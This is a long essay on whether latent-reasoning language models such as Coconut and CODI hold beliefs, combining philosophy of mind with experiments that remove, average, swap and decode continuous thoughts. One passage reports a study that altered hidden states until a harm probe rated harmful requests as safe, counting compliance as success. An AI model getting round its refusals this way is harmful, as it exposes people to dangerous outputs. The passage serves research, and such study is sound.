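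### A lookup table and a shortcut

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine, later known as Blockhead, that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in a giant database of possible exchanges. He intended it as a counterexample to the Turing test. It is also a problem for anyone who thinks behavior settles what a system believes, because Blockhead behaves like a believer but only retrieves strings.

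Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally Blockheads, because they produce text that is not in their training data and can memorize only a limited amount. An interpretationist can add that no physical machine could store every possible conversation, so what the theory implies about such a machine matters little.

A table for problems like Carmen's, however, would fit on a laptop. With four numbers, each from 1 to 100, it would need 100 million rows. An interpretationist can deny that the table has beliefs because its behavior is too limited, but would then have to deny beliefs to a Coconut model that gave the same answers to the same questions and could do nothing else. If that Coconut model has beliefs and the table doesn't, the difference must be in how they produce their answers. An interpretationist who accepts this has accepted that belief depends partly on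 internal processing, though this condition is much weaker than Fodor's.

The difference often does show up in behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. At first the network memorized its training examples, so it got all of them right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method and did well on both. It then lost the memorized answers. Nobody could tell the early network from the late one by their answers to the training examples alone. A dispositional account can distinguish them because it includes the answers each would give to questions nobody has asked yet.

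The view that belief needs no inner vehicle has more difficulty when two models use different general methods. One model calculates 10 × 3 = 30 minutes for the crosswords and 5 × 8 = 40 for the sudokus, then adds them to get 70. Another counts each crossword as two sudokus because it takes twice as long, so Carmen did the equivalent of 2 × 3 + 8 = 14 sudokus, which took 5 × 14 = 70 minutes. Both would answer 30 if asked about the crosswords, but only the first used 30 to reach 70. An interpretationist can say that both models believe the crosswords took 30 minutes, but this leaves out whether the belief contributed to the answer. A dispositionalist could include how each model would respond to changes in its hidden states, but then the account is no longer only about behavior.

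### Three conditions for common-sense belief

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that common sense does require an answer to that question. In their example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He infers that the butler is lying. He could have inferred this from either belief or from both, and common sense assumes that there is a fact about which it was.

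According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense treats beliefs as functionally discrete, meaning that someone can gain or lose them one at a time. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs are also semantically interpretable, in that Clouseau's belief, for example, has its effects because it is the belief *that the train is out of service*. Each belief can also cause an inference or action on one occasion and be idle on another. Ramsey and colleagues call this combination propositional modularity.

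They then describe a network that seems to violate it. Network A has 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. They trained it on 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. It also generalized a little, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales" without having been trained on either. But no weight or unit stores the proposition that dogs have fur. Each weight helps to store many propositions, and nearly everything in the network contributes to every answer. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network used a particular proposition on a particular occasion.

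They also trained Network B on the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of A and B differ in many places, and no identifiable part of B corresponds to the added proposition. In an older kind of model, which has a separate node for each proposition, the addition would just be one more node. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but their weights and units share no feature that would make "believes that dogs have fur" a useful scientific category.

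Ramsey and colleagues argue that if human memory works like this, nothing in us is a belief in the common-sense meaning of the word. They defend only that conditional. They thought it too early to say whether such networks were good models of memory, and they excluded networks that merely implement a system of symbols. They need one more step to reach eliminativism, because a bad theory can still be about real things. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but the planets exist. Phlogiston, which chemists once thought escaped from burning things, does not exist, because nothing in the later theory was similar enough to identify with it. They admit that telling these two kinds of case apart is a judgment call.

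### What a latent model would need

Ramsey and colleagues wrote about beliefs stored in the weights, so the conditions need some adjustment to apply to an active belief in a continuous thought.

| Condition | A vector would satisfy it if | It would fail if |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | The same feature of the vector stood for the time on crosswords in many problems. | Every reading of the vector worked for only one problem. |
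| Discrete | Researchers could change the 30 to 20 and leave the 40 for sudokus alone. | Any change to one subtotal also changed the other. |
| Separately causal | The 30 helped produce the total but was idle when the question was only about sudokus. | The contents always acted together, so nobody could say which had produced the answer. |

The model that counts in sudokus would fail all three tests for the 30, because it never computes 30, but it might pass them for the 14. Researchers test for separate causal roles mainly by patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another run.

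A written trace easily meets the second condition, since anyone can delete one equation and leave the next. Moving the reasoning into vectors removes this most obvious example of a discrete state. But the trace probably never persuaded eliminativists, because the network that wrote it was just as distributed as one that reasons in vectors.

Ramsey and colleagues considered identifying the belief that dogs have fur with the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network receives that proposition. This would support the case that a latent model has beliefs. They replied that such patterns are too brief. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a network shows only one pattern at a time. This objection is good for standing beliefs but much weaker for a subtotal, which a person might also hold in mind for only a few seconds. The Coconut model's six thoughts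 also stay in the sequence together, so a researcher can alter one and leave the others unchanged.

Another proposal identified beliefs with lasting dispositions to produce patterns of activity. Ramsey and colleagues replied that in a distributed network the dispositions behind different patterns are inseparable, so one cannot be active while another is idle. This will not trouble interpretationists, because their view does not require beliefs to be separate inner causes.

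### Has anyone found the missing states?

The main objection to the argument is that a network might store propositions separately even if nobody can see this by looking at its weights. A word processor may scatter a sentence across many memory addresses, yet someone who knew the system could erase that sentence and no other. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that discovering such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought the burden was on their critics to show that one was likely to exist.

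Critics now have a better answer than they did in 1990 to the claim that distributed networks cannot have discrete states. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which researchers erased information about a subject's number (singular or plural) from a model's hidden states, and the model became worse at making verbs agree. McCoy and colleagues moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer without disturbing the rest of the sentence. So information can be spread over many numerical values and still be changed separately. But the edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome worked in only one direction, and Henry's belief about his keys would not change that way. The evidence is against the claim, but it leaves open how many of a model's states are discrete enough.

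William Lycan offered a different reply, which doesn't depend on finding such states. He expected "belief" to refer to an information-bearing inner state, even if that state had only a few of the properties common sense gives it. If a vector carried the subtotal but its contents always acted together, we could say that beliefs are less separate than we thought. Ramsey and colleagues object that by this standard phlogiston exists too, since chemists could have said that phlogiston was oxygen and that they had been wrong about a lot of things. They have a point, but a state that carried the subtotal and helped produce the total would be much closer to a belief than oxygen is to phlogiston.

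One can also reject the eliminativists' account of common sense. As Egan notes in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, eliminativist arguments presuppose that our everyday talk of beliefs is a theory that science could replace. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) argue in *What is folk psychology?* that the term "folk psychology" is ambiguous in an important way. Dennett would say that we use belief talk to find patterns in behavior, and that in doing so we claim little about what is in the head. But we care whether Clouseau was thinking of the hotel or the train, and we may not be able to tell from a pattern in his behavior.

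### Thinking by association

The view that language models may have beliefs but do not reason from them is easy to confuse with eliminativism. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue in *How LLMs Might Think* that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. On this view, the thought of Paris brings up the thought of France without the model following a rule or acting on a reason.

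Gottlieb and colleagues test whether a transition between thoughts is associative by looking at how it can be changed. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, will feel sick at the smell of it, even after learning that poison was to blame. Reasoning with them doesn't help, but extinction (repeated exposure to the smell without the sickness) or counterconditioning (pairing the smell with something pleasant) does. An inference, however, can be changed by a good reason. If extinction and counterconditioning are the only direct ways to change a transition, it is probably associative.

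They then describe ways to change a language model. A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously". Further training on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, weakens the link, and they count this as extinction. When human raters give low scores to rude replies, training makes such replies rarer, which they count as counterconditioning. Adjusting the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, doesn't act on any particular transition, and they compare this adjustment to putting electrodes in someone's brain.

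That leaves talking to the model, which looks very much like giving it reasons. If someone tells a model that Carmen never finished the crosswords and asks only about the sudokus, it may answer 40. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this doesn't look like ordinary association, but they argue that it still isn't a response to reasons, because acting for a reason requires believing it. They take beliefs to be standing states in the weights, which a conversation doesn't change, so on their view the model cannot come to believe what it has just read.

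This argument proves too much, because it implies that no model could believe a subtotal in a new problem, even one it had written down. It also fits poorly with their definition of thoughts, which includes active judgments as well as standing beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein answer a similar argument by saying that a model's active representations can change in response to evidence during a conversation, even if its standing ones cannot. A person with severe amnesia, who will forget the conversation within ten minutes, can still change her mind when someone tells her that Baltimore is not in Texas.

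There is also evidence from inside models. Millière and Buckner describe a small transformer that Wu and colleagues trained to trace variables through short programs. Given a = 5, b = a and c = b, for example, it must work out that c is 5. The model began with shallow shortcuts and ended with a method that worked whatever the names and values were. Applying a rule regardless of content is what usually distinguishes inference from association. Gottlieb and colleagues can reply that the model was trained on a formal task, and they cite other work suggesting that transformers do not bind variables. It is unclear how far Wu and colleagues' result extends to models trained on ordinary text.

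Gottlieb and colleagues' test is harder to apply to hidden reasoning. If a model writes "10 × 3 = 20", a user can stop it there, point out the mistake and see whether the total changes. In a Coconut run, the user can't correct the model until the hidden steps are over. A researcher could change a vector mid-run, but by their standard that may be more like using electrodes than giving a reason. If so, their test could show whether the model responds to reasons between answers, but not whether one hidden step follows from another by inference.

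## Whether the hidden steps do any of the reasoning

If a hidden step makes no difference to a model's answer, it is unlikely to carry a belief that the model used to reach that answer. In the Coconut run on Carmen's problem, 30 ranks first when researchers decode the second hidden vector. But the model might have computed the 70 while processing the question, without using its continuous thoughts. Anyone who thinks that a continuous thought carries a belief about the subtotal, whether or not the thought is built like a sentence, has to rule this out. Only an interpretationist doesn't have to, since on that view no particular inner state has to carry the belief.

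A Coconut model could score well without using anything in the hidden states it receives back as input. It also learns from written solutions and gets extra positions between the question and the answer at which to compute, and these could account for the high score.

### Pause tokens in place of thoughts

Hao and colleagues trained several other models that help separate these effects. For one, they used the same training stages as Coconut but deleted the written steps without replacing them with thoughts. Another had pause tokens in place of the thoughts. A pause token has the same embedding in every problem, so it contains nothing about Carmen, but the model can still use attention to gather information from the question at that position. They also added pause tokens to a model trained without written solutions.

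| Training | Between question and answer | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | Nothing | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Questions and answers only | Pause tokens | 16.4% | 77.7% | 75.9% |
| Staged, with written solutions | Nothing | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Staged, with written solutions | Pause tokens | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Staged, with written solutions | Continuous thoughts | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |

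On ProsQA, the staged training accounts for almost all of Coconut's lead over answering directly. Continuous thoughts score 0.4 points higher than pause tokens, a difference within the margin of error.

On GSM8k, by contrast, staged training adds 5 points, pause tokens add another 2.5, and continuous thoughts add 10 more. Accuracy also rose as Hao and colleagues increased the number of continuous thoughts per written step from zero to one to two. Feeding back hidden states would help with arithmetic because each continuous thought starts from the output of the one before, so the model can work out 30 in one pass and add it to 40 in a later one. A model processes all its pause tokens in parallel, so it can't finish a calculation at one token and start from the result at the next.

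But these are separate models that learned in different ways. To find out how a particular model uses its thoughts, researchers have to remove or change those thoughts after training.

### Stopping the thoughts early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the marker that ends latent mode after zero to five thoughts, instead of the usual six, and measured how much of its reasoning each model needed before its answer stopped changing. For comparison, they removed whole steps from the reasoning of models that write it out. Their arithmetic dataset, GSM8k-Aug, uses the GSM8k test problems with a much larger training set.

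| Base model and test | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, GSM8k-Aug | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-2 Small, ProntoQA | 47% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| GPT-2 Small, ProsQA | 98% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2-1B, GSM8k-Aug | 91% | 23% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2-1B, ProntoQA | 55% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.2-1B, ProsQA | 75% | 0% | 0.7% |

On the two logic tests, the latent models almost always give the same answer with no thoughts as with six. The thoughts don't seem to raise the probability of the final answer either, because it is close to 1 from the start. On arithmetic, the GPT-2 version of Coconut needs about four of its six thoughts on average, and the Llama version needs between one and two.

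A model given no continuous thoughts still does hidden computation, because the question passes through all of its layers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that a model might search for the answer to a ProsQA problem while it reads the question. So their result is evidence against the claim that the continuous thoughts do the reasoning, but not against hidden reasoning in general.

### One model, three ways to answer

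Comparing a latent model with one that answers directly is usually unfair, because only the latent model has learned from written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore adopted a method that Cywiński and colleagues had used on CODI. They trained each model to use the same weights to answer directly, after written reasoning or after continuous thoughts, depending on the control tokens in the input.

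| Method and base model | Test | Direct | Written | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 Small | ProsQA | 94.2% | 88.2% | 94.2% |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2-1B | ProsQA | 99.8% | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| CODI, GPT-2 Small | ProsQA | 79.8% | 72.6% | 80.0% |
| CODI, Llama 3.2-1B | ProsQA | 96.8% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Coconut, GPT-2 Small | GSM8k-Aug | 22.4% | 41.3% | 22.1% |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2-1B | GSM8k-Aug | 29.2% | 59.4% | 30.1% |
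| CODI, GPT-2 Small | GSM8k-Aug | 27.8% | 37.2% | 33.7% |
| CODI, Llama 3.2-1B | GSM8k-Aug | 36.1% | 53.6% | 33.7% |

The advantage of latent reasoning disappears on ProsQA, as the other experiments would suggest, and mostly disappears on arithmetic too. Only the GPT-2 version of CODI clearly gains from its latent thoughts, by about 6 points. For the Llama version, Cywiński and colleagues found a gain of about 5 points, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a loss of 2. Both results are far below the gain of almost 25 points that CODI's developers reported over a separately trained model that answered directly.

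The thoughts in an ordinary Coconut model may still help with arithmetic. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2 with Coconut alone, it got 33.1% on GSM8k-Aug, but the version trained to answer in three ways got only 22.1% when it used its thoughts. Learning all three seems to have improved the direct answers and harmed the latent ones, perhaps because a model that also has to answer directly has less to gain from learning to use its thoughts. Still, the experiment shows that a good part of the reported advantage of latent reasoning comes from training on written solutions.

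### A model that cannot do without its thoughts

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, also removed the thoughts from a GPT-2 model trained with Coconut on ProsQA. Its accuracy was 99.0% with six thoughts and 96.6% with none. They suggest that the thoughts mainly make the model more confident in an answer it already favors. However, the model solved 17 of the 500 problems only with its thoughts. In these cases it didn't seem to have settled on an answer after reading the question, so the thoughts may have contributed to the reasoning.

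Small models with no earlier training on ordinary text gave a very different result. These models learned a simplified version of ProsQA with a vocabulary of only 40 tokens.

| | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With thoughts | 94.5% | 96.2% | 80.7% | 61.6% |
| Without thoughts | 13.8% | 16.0% | 62.8% | 63.0% |

The two-layer model depends heavily on its thoughts, while the twelve-layer model does no better with them than without them. The deeper model gets only about 62% right, so it has more likely learned a shortcut that often fails than a way to do the whole search in a single pass. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues think that extra layers make such shortcuts easier to learn, and that a model uses its thoughts for search only if it is too shallow to find an easier way.

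The 13.8% figure may exaggerate the effect of removing the thoughts. During training, the model learned to name the first category on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on. Without any thoughts, it may name a category near the start of the path instead of trying to answer. Still, a two-layer model probably could not follow a path of several links 94.5% of the time unless its thoughts carried information from one link to the next.

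### Changing and swapping the thoughts

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, trained four larger models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, on ProntoQA with written reasoning or with five continuous thoughts. They then tried to influence the models' answers by altering the reasoning or the thoughts.

In one experiment, they gave the models harmful requests. They trained a probe to detect harmful requests from the hidden states, then changed those states by the smallest amount that made the probe classify the request as safe. An intervention succeeded if the model then complied. For Llama 3 8B, the success rate was 50% when they changed the written reasoning and 5% when they changed the thoughts. For Llama 2 7B, the rates were 58% and 0%. The gap was smaller for Falcon 3 7B (12% and 0%) and almost absent for Qwen 2.5 7B (12% and 10%). Attempts to give the models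 a more cheerful personality had similar results.

The results show that the thoughts had little influence on whether a model refused a request or sounded cheerful. This is weak evidence about whether the thoughts do any reasoning, because learning to solve ProntoQA puzzles doesn't require a model to keep information about harm or mood in them.

In a second, more relevant experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave each model the thoughts or the written reasoning it had produced for a different MMLU question.

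| Model | Written: accuracy before and after | Thoughts: accuracy before and after | Answers changed, written and thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8%, 43.4% | 60.9%, 61.0% | 52.8%, 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2%, 25.3% | 39.7%, 40.6% | 73.1%, 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2%, 37.3% | 71.3%, 69.9% | 62.3%, 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5%, 23.7% | 74.4%, 71.0% | 74.9%, 23.1% |

If the thoughts had contained reasoning about a particular question, swapping them should have done much more damage. The contrast with written reasoning may be partly due to models copying answers from the written trace, since a trace from another question can name the wrong option. The tests also favored a negative result, because MMLU mostly requires knowledge and the models had learned to use their thoughts on ProntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models did not need them. So the experiment extends the negative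 findings to larger models, but not to arithmetic.

### Shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Coconut training encourages a model to rely on superficial cues. They trained Llama 3 8B on a version of MMLU in which option C was correct about 75% of the time, then tested it on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly across the options. About 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% for a model trained on the original questions.

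They then used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They gave some questions an extra passage, which was full of information related to the answer but did not state it. A model trained with these passages was right almost every time when the passage pointed to the correct answer. It got 13% right with no passage, and almost none when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without them got slightly over 60% right in all three cases.

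These effects are large, but the experiments include no comparison model that writes out its reasoning, and such a model might learn the same shortcuts from the same data. Zhang and colleagues report that errors caused by the passages rose from 20% after the first pass through the training data, which used only written reasoning, to nearly 100% after the second, which introduced continuous thoughts. But the second pass also gave the model more practice with the misleading passages, so the thoughts may not have caused the increase. Zhang and colleagues suggest that continuous thoughts amplify shortcuts, though they acknowledge that this explanation is largely speculative. It is also hard to reconcile with their finding that swapping the thoughts barely affects accuracy.

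Taking a shortcut is also compatible with having beliefs. A student who always guesses C may do so because she believes that C is usually right.

### Necessary but interchangeable steps

A model can depend on its hidden steps without using any information in them about the problem. *CALR* (2026) reports an example in a latent reasoner that works with images of text. Removing the link between its hidden steps and its answers lowered accuracy by 42 points, yet the answers did not depend on which problem the steps came from. The steps apparently worked as a general signal to the part of the model that answers. Such a signal would be the same for every puzzle, so it could not carry a belief about Carmen.

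*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) describes tests of four designs that reason about pictures in hidden vectors. For each design, at least one way of replacing the vectors with uninformative ones left accuracy roughly unchanged. The negative findings therefore extend beyond Coconut and small text models.

The thoughts in Coconut and CODI are not interchangeable on arithmetic, however. Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each thought with the average of the thoughts at that position across many problems, which removes whatever is specific to one problem. Accuracy on the logic tests changed by at most 0.2 points. Accuracy on GSM8k-Aug fell by 26 points for Coconut and 31.5 for CODI with GPT-2, and by 5.8 and 25 points, respectively, with Llama.

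The GPT-2 Coconut model's score fell to about 7%, less than half that of a model that answers directly. Some of the damage may come from the averages being unlike any thought the model had produced before. But the size of the drop makes it unlikely that the model was using its thoughts only as extra room to compute. The Llama version of Coconut is a consistent exception. It lost only 5.8 points, needed less than a quarter of its thoughts, and had been only 5.6 points better than direct answering to begin with.

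In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one of the six thoughts to zero in Coconut and CODI, using base models of up to 4 billion weights, and let the model continue. On GSM8k, this changed 10–20% or more of the answers for several models. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, it mostly changed less than 10%. The effect depended on which thought they removed, and in several cases it was largest for thoughts in the middle of the sequence.

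Removing a single thought can understate its importance, even when the change is only 10% to 20%. If the second thought is removed from the run on Carmen's problem, the model may recompute the 30, just as it could after losing a written equation. Two thoughts might also contain the same subtotal, so the model could lose either one and still get the answer, much as Clouseau could have caught the butler with either of his two beliefs. Removal can also overstate a thought's importance, because a vector of zeros is as unfamiliar to the model as an average and may cause errors unrelated to lost information.

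Li and colleagues also traced which later steps each removal affected. In written reasoning, a step mostly influenced the one right after it. The influence of a continuous thought often skipped the steps right after it, and in Coconut it often went straight from an early thought to the last. That would make sense in Carmen's case, because the model can work out the 40 without the 30.

### Easy tasks and small models

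Defenders of latent reasoning can reply that the logic tests are too easy. Hao and colleagues say that computational capacity may not limit a model's performance on ProntoQA and ProsQA, since versions without thoughts also do very well. In one ProntoQA problem, Max is both a vumpus and a lorpus, and the model has to work out whether he is wooden. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that one can solve every ProntoQA problem by moving at each step to the category that leads to the most others. The question also mentions that category most often, so a model could get full marks by counting words.

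This is a good defense of latent reasoning as a method, but it weakens Hao and colleagues' main evidence that continuous thoughts are better than written steps for planning. That evidence is their results on ProsQA, which they designed to require search. If a model can solve ProsQA without continuous thoughts, its score is not evidence of what continuous thoughts can do.

The evidence so far suggests that larger models rely less on their thoughts, which counts against another possible reply, that most of these models are tiny and larger ones might use their thoughts better. The Llama version of Coconut needs fewer thoughts than the GPT-2 version, and Li and colleagues found that removing a thought changed fewer answers in stronger models. This may be only because grade-school arithmetic is easier for a stronger model, which can do more of it in one pass. A fair test would need problems that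 a large model can't solve without intermediate steps, and none of these experiments gives such problems to a model with 7 billion weights or more.

The negative results also don't apply to recurrent-depth models such as Huginn, which can't solve GSM8k problems without its extra loops. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues say they have not yet studied such models.

### Which results bear on belief

The fine-tuned models' success on ProsQA and ProntoQA does not support the claim that continuous thoughts carry beliefs. When a model gives the same answer without continuous thoughts, any belief it used must be somewhere else, most likely in the hidden states it computed while reading the question. This does not help the sentential view, because those hidden states are not written sentences either. If a model works out that Max is not wooden before it produces any thought or word, the sentential account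 has the same difficulty with an ordinary model that answers directly.

The arithmetic results are more compatible with belief. The GPT-2 version of Coconut, which solved Carmen's problem, needs most of its thoughts and does badly when they contain nothing specific to the problem. The same test gives the same result for CODI with both base models. The two-layer model trained from scratch on ProsQA is another reasonable candidate for belief, although nobody has replaced its thoughts with averages to test whether their content matters.

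Even for these models, the experiments show only that something in the thoughts affects the answer. Averaging removes everything specific to Carmen's problem at once, including the subtotals, the numbers copied from the question and any early guess at the answer. If the model used only an early guess of 70, the 30 in the second vector had no effect on the answer.

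## Whether propositions can be read from the vectors

Replacing a continuous thought with an average can't show which of the thought's contents the model was using. To find out, researchers have to read what the vector contains and change one item without changing the rest. They can already do some of this for numbers, but a belief that Carmen's crosswords took 30 minutes requires more than the number 30.

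### Three ways to read a vector

Vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens, is the method that turned up the 30. For a hidden state h, it computes

scores = W × normalize(h)

where W is the model's output weights, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. It needs no training, so it can't learn to do the model's arithmetic for it. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that it shows only contents that fit in a single token, and that it misses information in directions the output weights don't pick up. In a problem about 30% of 120 watermelons, the list includes 30, and a reader has to guess that this means 30 percent. Normalizing also discards the vector's length, so anything the model recorded there would not show up.

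Probes can find information that the output weights do not use, because researchers train them on hidden states whose contents they already know. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a related tool, a linear map from continuous thoughts to the hidden states that a model computes when it writes out the corresponding steps. The map raised the cosine similarity between the thoughts and those hidden states by 0.61, where a similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. They conclude that the thoughts are compressed but faithful encodings of written steps.

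That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. The hidden states at the ends of arithmetic steps probably have a lot in common across problems, and a map could score well by predicting only what they share. Comparing the map with one that always predicts the average of these states would show how much of the match depends on the particular problem.

Patching can show whether the model uses a hidden state, by replacing it with one from another run. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, use three runs. The first is on the original problem, the second is on a partner problem with a different answer, and the third is on the partner problem with one hidden state restored from the first run. They then compute

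effect = 1 − D(third run) / D(second run)

where D is the distance between a run's next-token probabilities and those of the original run. An effect of 1 means that the restored state brought back the original output completely, and 0 means that it did nothing.

Patching transfers everything in the vector, so on its own it shows that the vector affects the model's answer without showing what the vector represents. The best evidence comes from combining methods. Researchers read a value that the vector seems to contain, change that value, and check whether the model gives the answer that the new value implies.

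### The readings for Carmen's problem

Dilgren and Wiegreffe list the ten highest-scoring tokens for each position in the hidden run. The model feeds the first six hidden states back in as continuous thoughts and computes the seventh while processing the sixth thought.

| Hidden state | Among the ten highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 10 near the top, 30 in tenth place |
| 2 | 30 in first place, followed by −20 and 20 |
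| 3 | No number in the top three, "plus" in tenth place |
| 4 | 5 and 8 near the top |
| 5 | 40 in first place |
| 6 | 30 in second place |
| 7 | 70 in first place |

The numbers for each multiplication appear one position before its result. The 30 also reappears in the sixth state, just before the 70, perhaps because the final addition uses it. The only sign of an operation is the "plus" in the third state, an odd place for it because the model has not yet computed the 40.

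This example is unusually tidy, and seven lists of ten tokens give a reader plenty of material to piece together a solution from. The example is therefore weak evidence without a count over many problems and a check on how often such patterns appear by chance.

### Searching for a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore automated the reading of the vectors. Their search starts from the final answer and looks at earlier positions for the numbers used in the last step. It then looks for the numbers used to produce those, and so on back to the start. They count a solution as found only if every step is present and each result comes after the numbers that produced it.

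The search found the reference solution in 54% of the problems that the GPT-2 version of Coconut answered correctly. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%. The figure rose to 93% when the researchers also let numbers in the question count as operands, so that only the other numbers had to appear in the vectors. As a control, they searched for five solutions of the same length taken from other problems. Across the models, the search found at least one of the five only 2% to 8% of the time, so the lists do not contain so much that any solution can be found in them.

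The 93% figure shows that the vectors contain intermediate results in a sensible order, but not that they contain the multiplications. In Carmen's problem, the question supplies the 10, 3, 5 and 8, so the search only needs to find 30 and 40 before 70. This reliance on the question's numbers is even clearer for the Llama version of Coconut and both versions of CODI, where the search succeeded in 65% to 71% of correct answers with those numbers allowed and in only 8% to 17% without them.

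Longer solutions are found less often. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the rate falls from 99% for two-step problems to 38% for five-step ones, and for the GPT-2 version of CODI it falls from 85% to 20%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe think the true rates are higher, because some failures come from the search rather than the model. In one problem, three people have 40, 36 and 46 crabs. The reference solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46. The vectors contain 36 and 46 but no 76, and the model may have added all three numbers at once, a valid solution that the search didn't cover. In another problem, a missing 21 may be represented by the tokens 210 and 2100. The crab example is convincing, but the second is less so, because a reader who knows which number is missing can often find something that resembles it.

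### Changing the question

A search for a known solution can't show how a model reached a wrong answer, and it can produce a false match when a number is there for some other reason. Dilgren and Wiegreffe devised a second search that doesn't require knowing the solution. At each position, it takes the highest-ranked whole number as the result of a step and lists the sums that could have produced it. It then changes a number in the question, runs the model again and checks whether the result at that position changes as the proposed sum predicts.

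In one example, Ali has won 22 medals, Izzy has won 5 fewer, and the question also mentions the number 10. The third vector decodes to 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. Changing the 5 can distinguish the two calculations because it moves their results in opposite directions, whereas changing the 22 moves both by the same amount. Over three changes to the question, 22 − 5 matched the new reading every time and 5 + 22 − 10 only once.

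The researchers ran the search on 460 problems whose numbers were all different and all single tokens. When the GPT-2 version of Coconut answered correctly, the search found a complete solution in 93% of cases if each step had to pass the test under one of three changes to the numbers, 84% if it had to pass under two, and 67% if it had to pass under all three. The 67% figure is the most reliable. The wrong sum in Ali's problem would have passed the loosest test. However, the strictest test probably misses some real steps, because the model may miscalculate or solve the problem differently once the numbers change.

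The search did much worse on wrong answers than on correct ones, by up to 62 percentage points for the same model. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps in these cases, which makes mistakes more likely. If that is right, an unreadable run would be a useful warning that the answer is wrong. The search also found solutions up to 49 percentage points less often in the Llama version of Coconut, which relied least on its thoughts in the tests of necessity.

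If a number in the vector changes with the question, it is not there by accident. But the researchers changed the question and not the vector, so everything else the model computed from the question changed too. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that neither search proves that the model uses the solution that the search finds. They add that the readings may be clear only because Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, and that a model that learned latent reasoning another way might be much harder to read.

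Aswal and colleagues' results support the first warning. They trained a version of GPT-2 in the same stages as Coconut but gave it learned pause tokens in place of continuous thoughts. Its hidden states at the pause positions decoded to a number from the written solution more often than CODI's thoughts did. But the pause-token model solved only 26.4% of the arithmetic problems, while CODI solved 41.8%. Removing the pause tokens lowered its accuracy by 5 points, while removing the thoughts lowered CODI's by 16. A model can therefore have more readable subtotals than another model and still depend on them less.

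The readings can still be right, since a model with pause tokens also has to get from the question to the answer and may well work out some subtotals at those positions. But the control shows that we can't infer from a readable number that feeding back hidden states produced it, or that the answer depends on it. Aswal and colleagues also found that the match between each thought and the written step at the same position got sharply worse for later steps in every model. So the thoughts are not a transcript of the written solution in order, even when they contain its numbers.

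### Changing the vector

The clearest evidence that a model uses a decoded number comes from a December 2025 study of CODI with Llama 3.2-1B by Cywiński and colleagues. Dilgren and Wiegreffe drew on this study for their own experiments. In one problem, a team has 3 members, recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 people. The solution is 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. Cywiński and colleagues generated 1,000 such problems from 20 templates. Using vocabulary projection, they found the first intermediate value in the third of the six vectors and the second in the fifth.

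The researchers then replaced vectors with averages taken from other problems. Accuracy fell when they replaced the third or fifth vector with an average from problems that had a different intermediate value. Otherwise, it stayed the same.

In a further test, the researchers patched a new value into the fifth vector and checked whether the model gave the answer that value implied. In the team problem, changing the 16 to 20 should change the answer to 28. The model gave the implied answer much more often than it did without the patch or with a random vector, which is hard to explain if the patch merely confused it. It still didn't give that answer very often. One likely reason is that the question still led to the original answer, and the model can work out part of the solution from the question alone.

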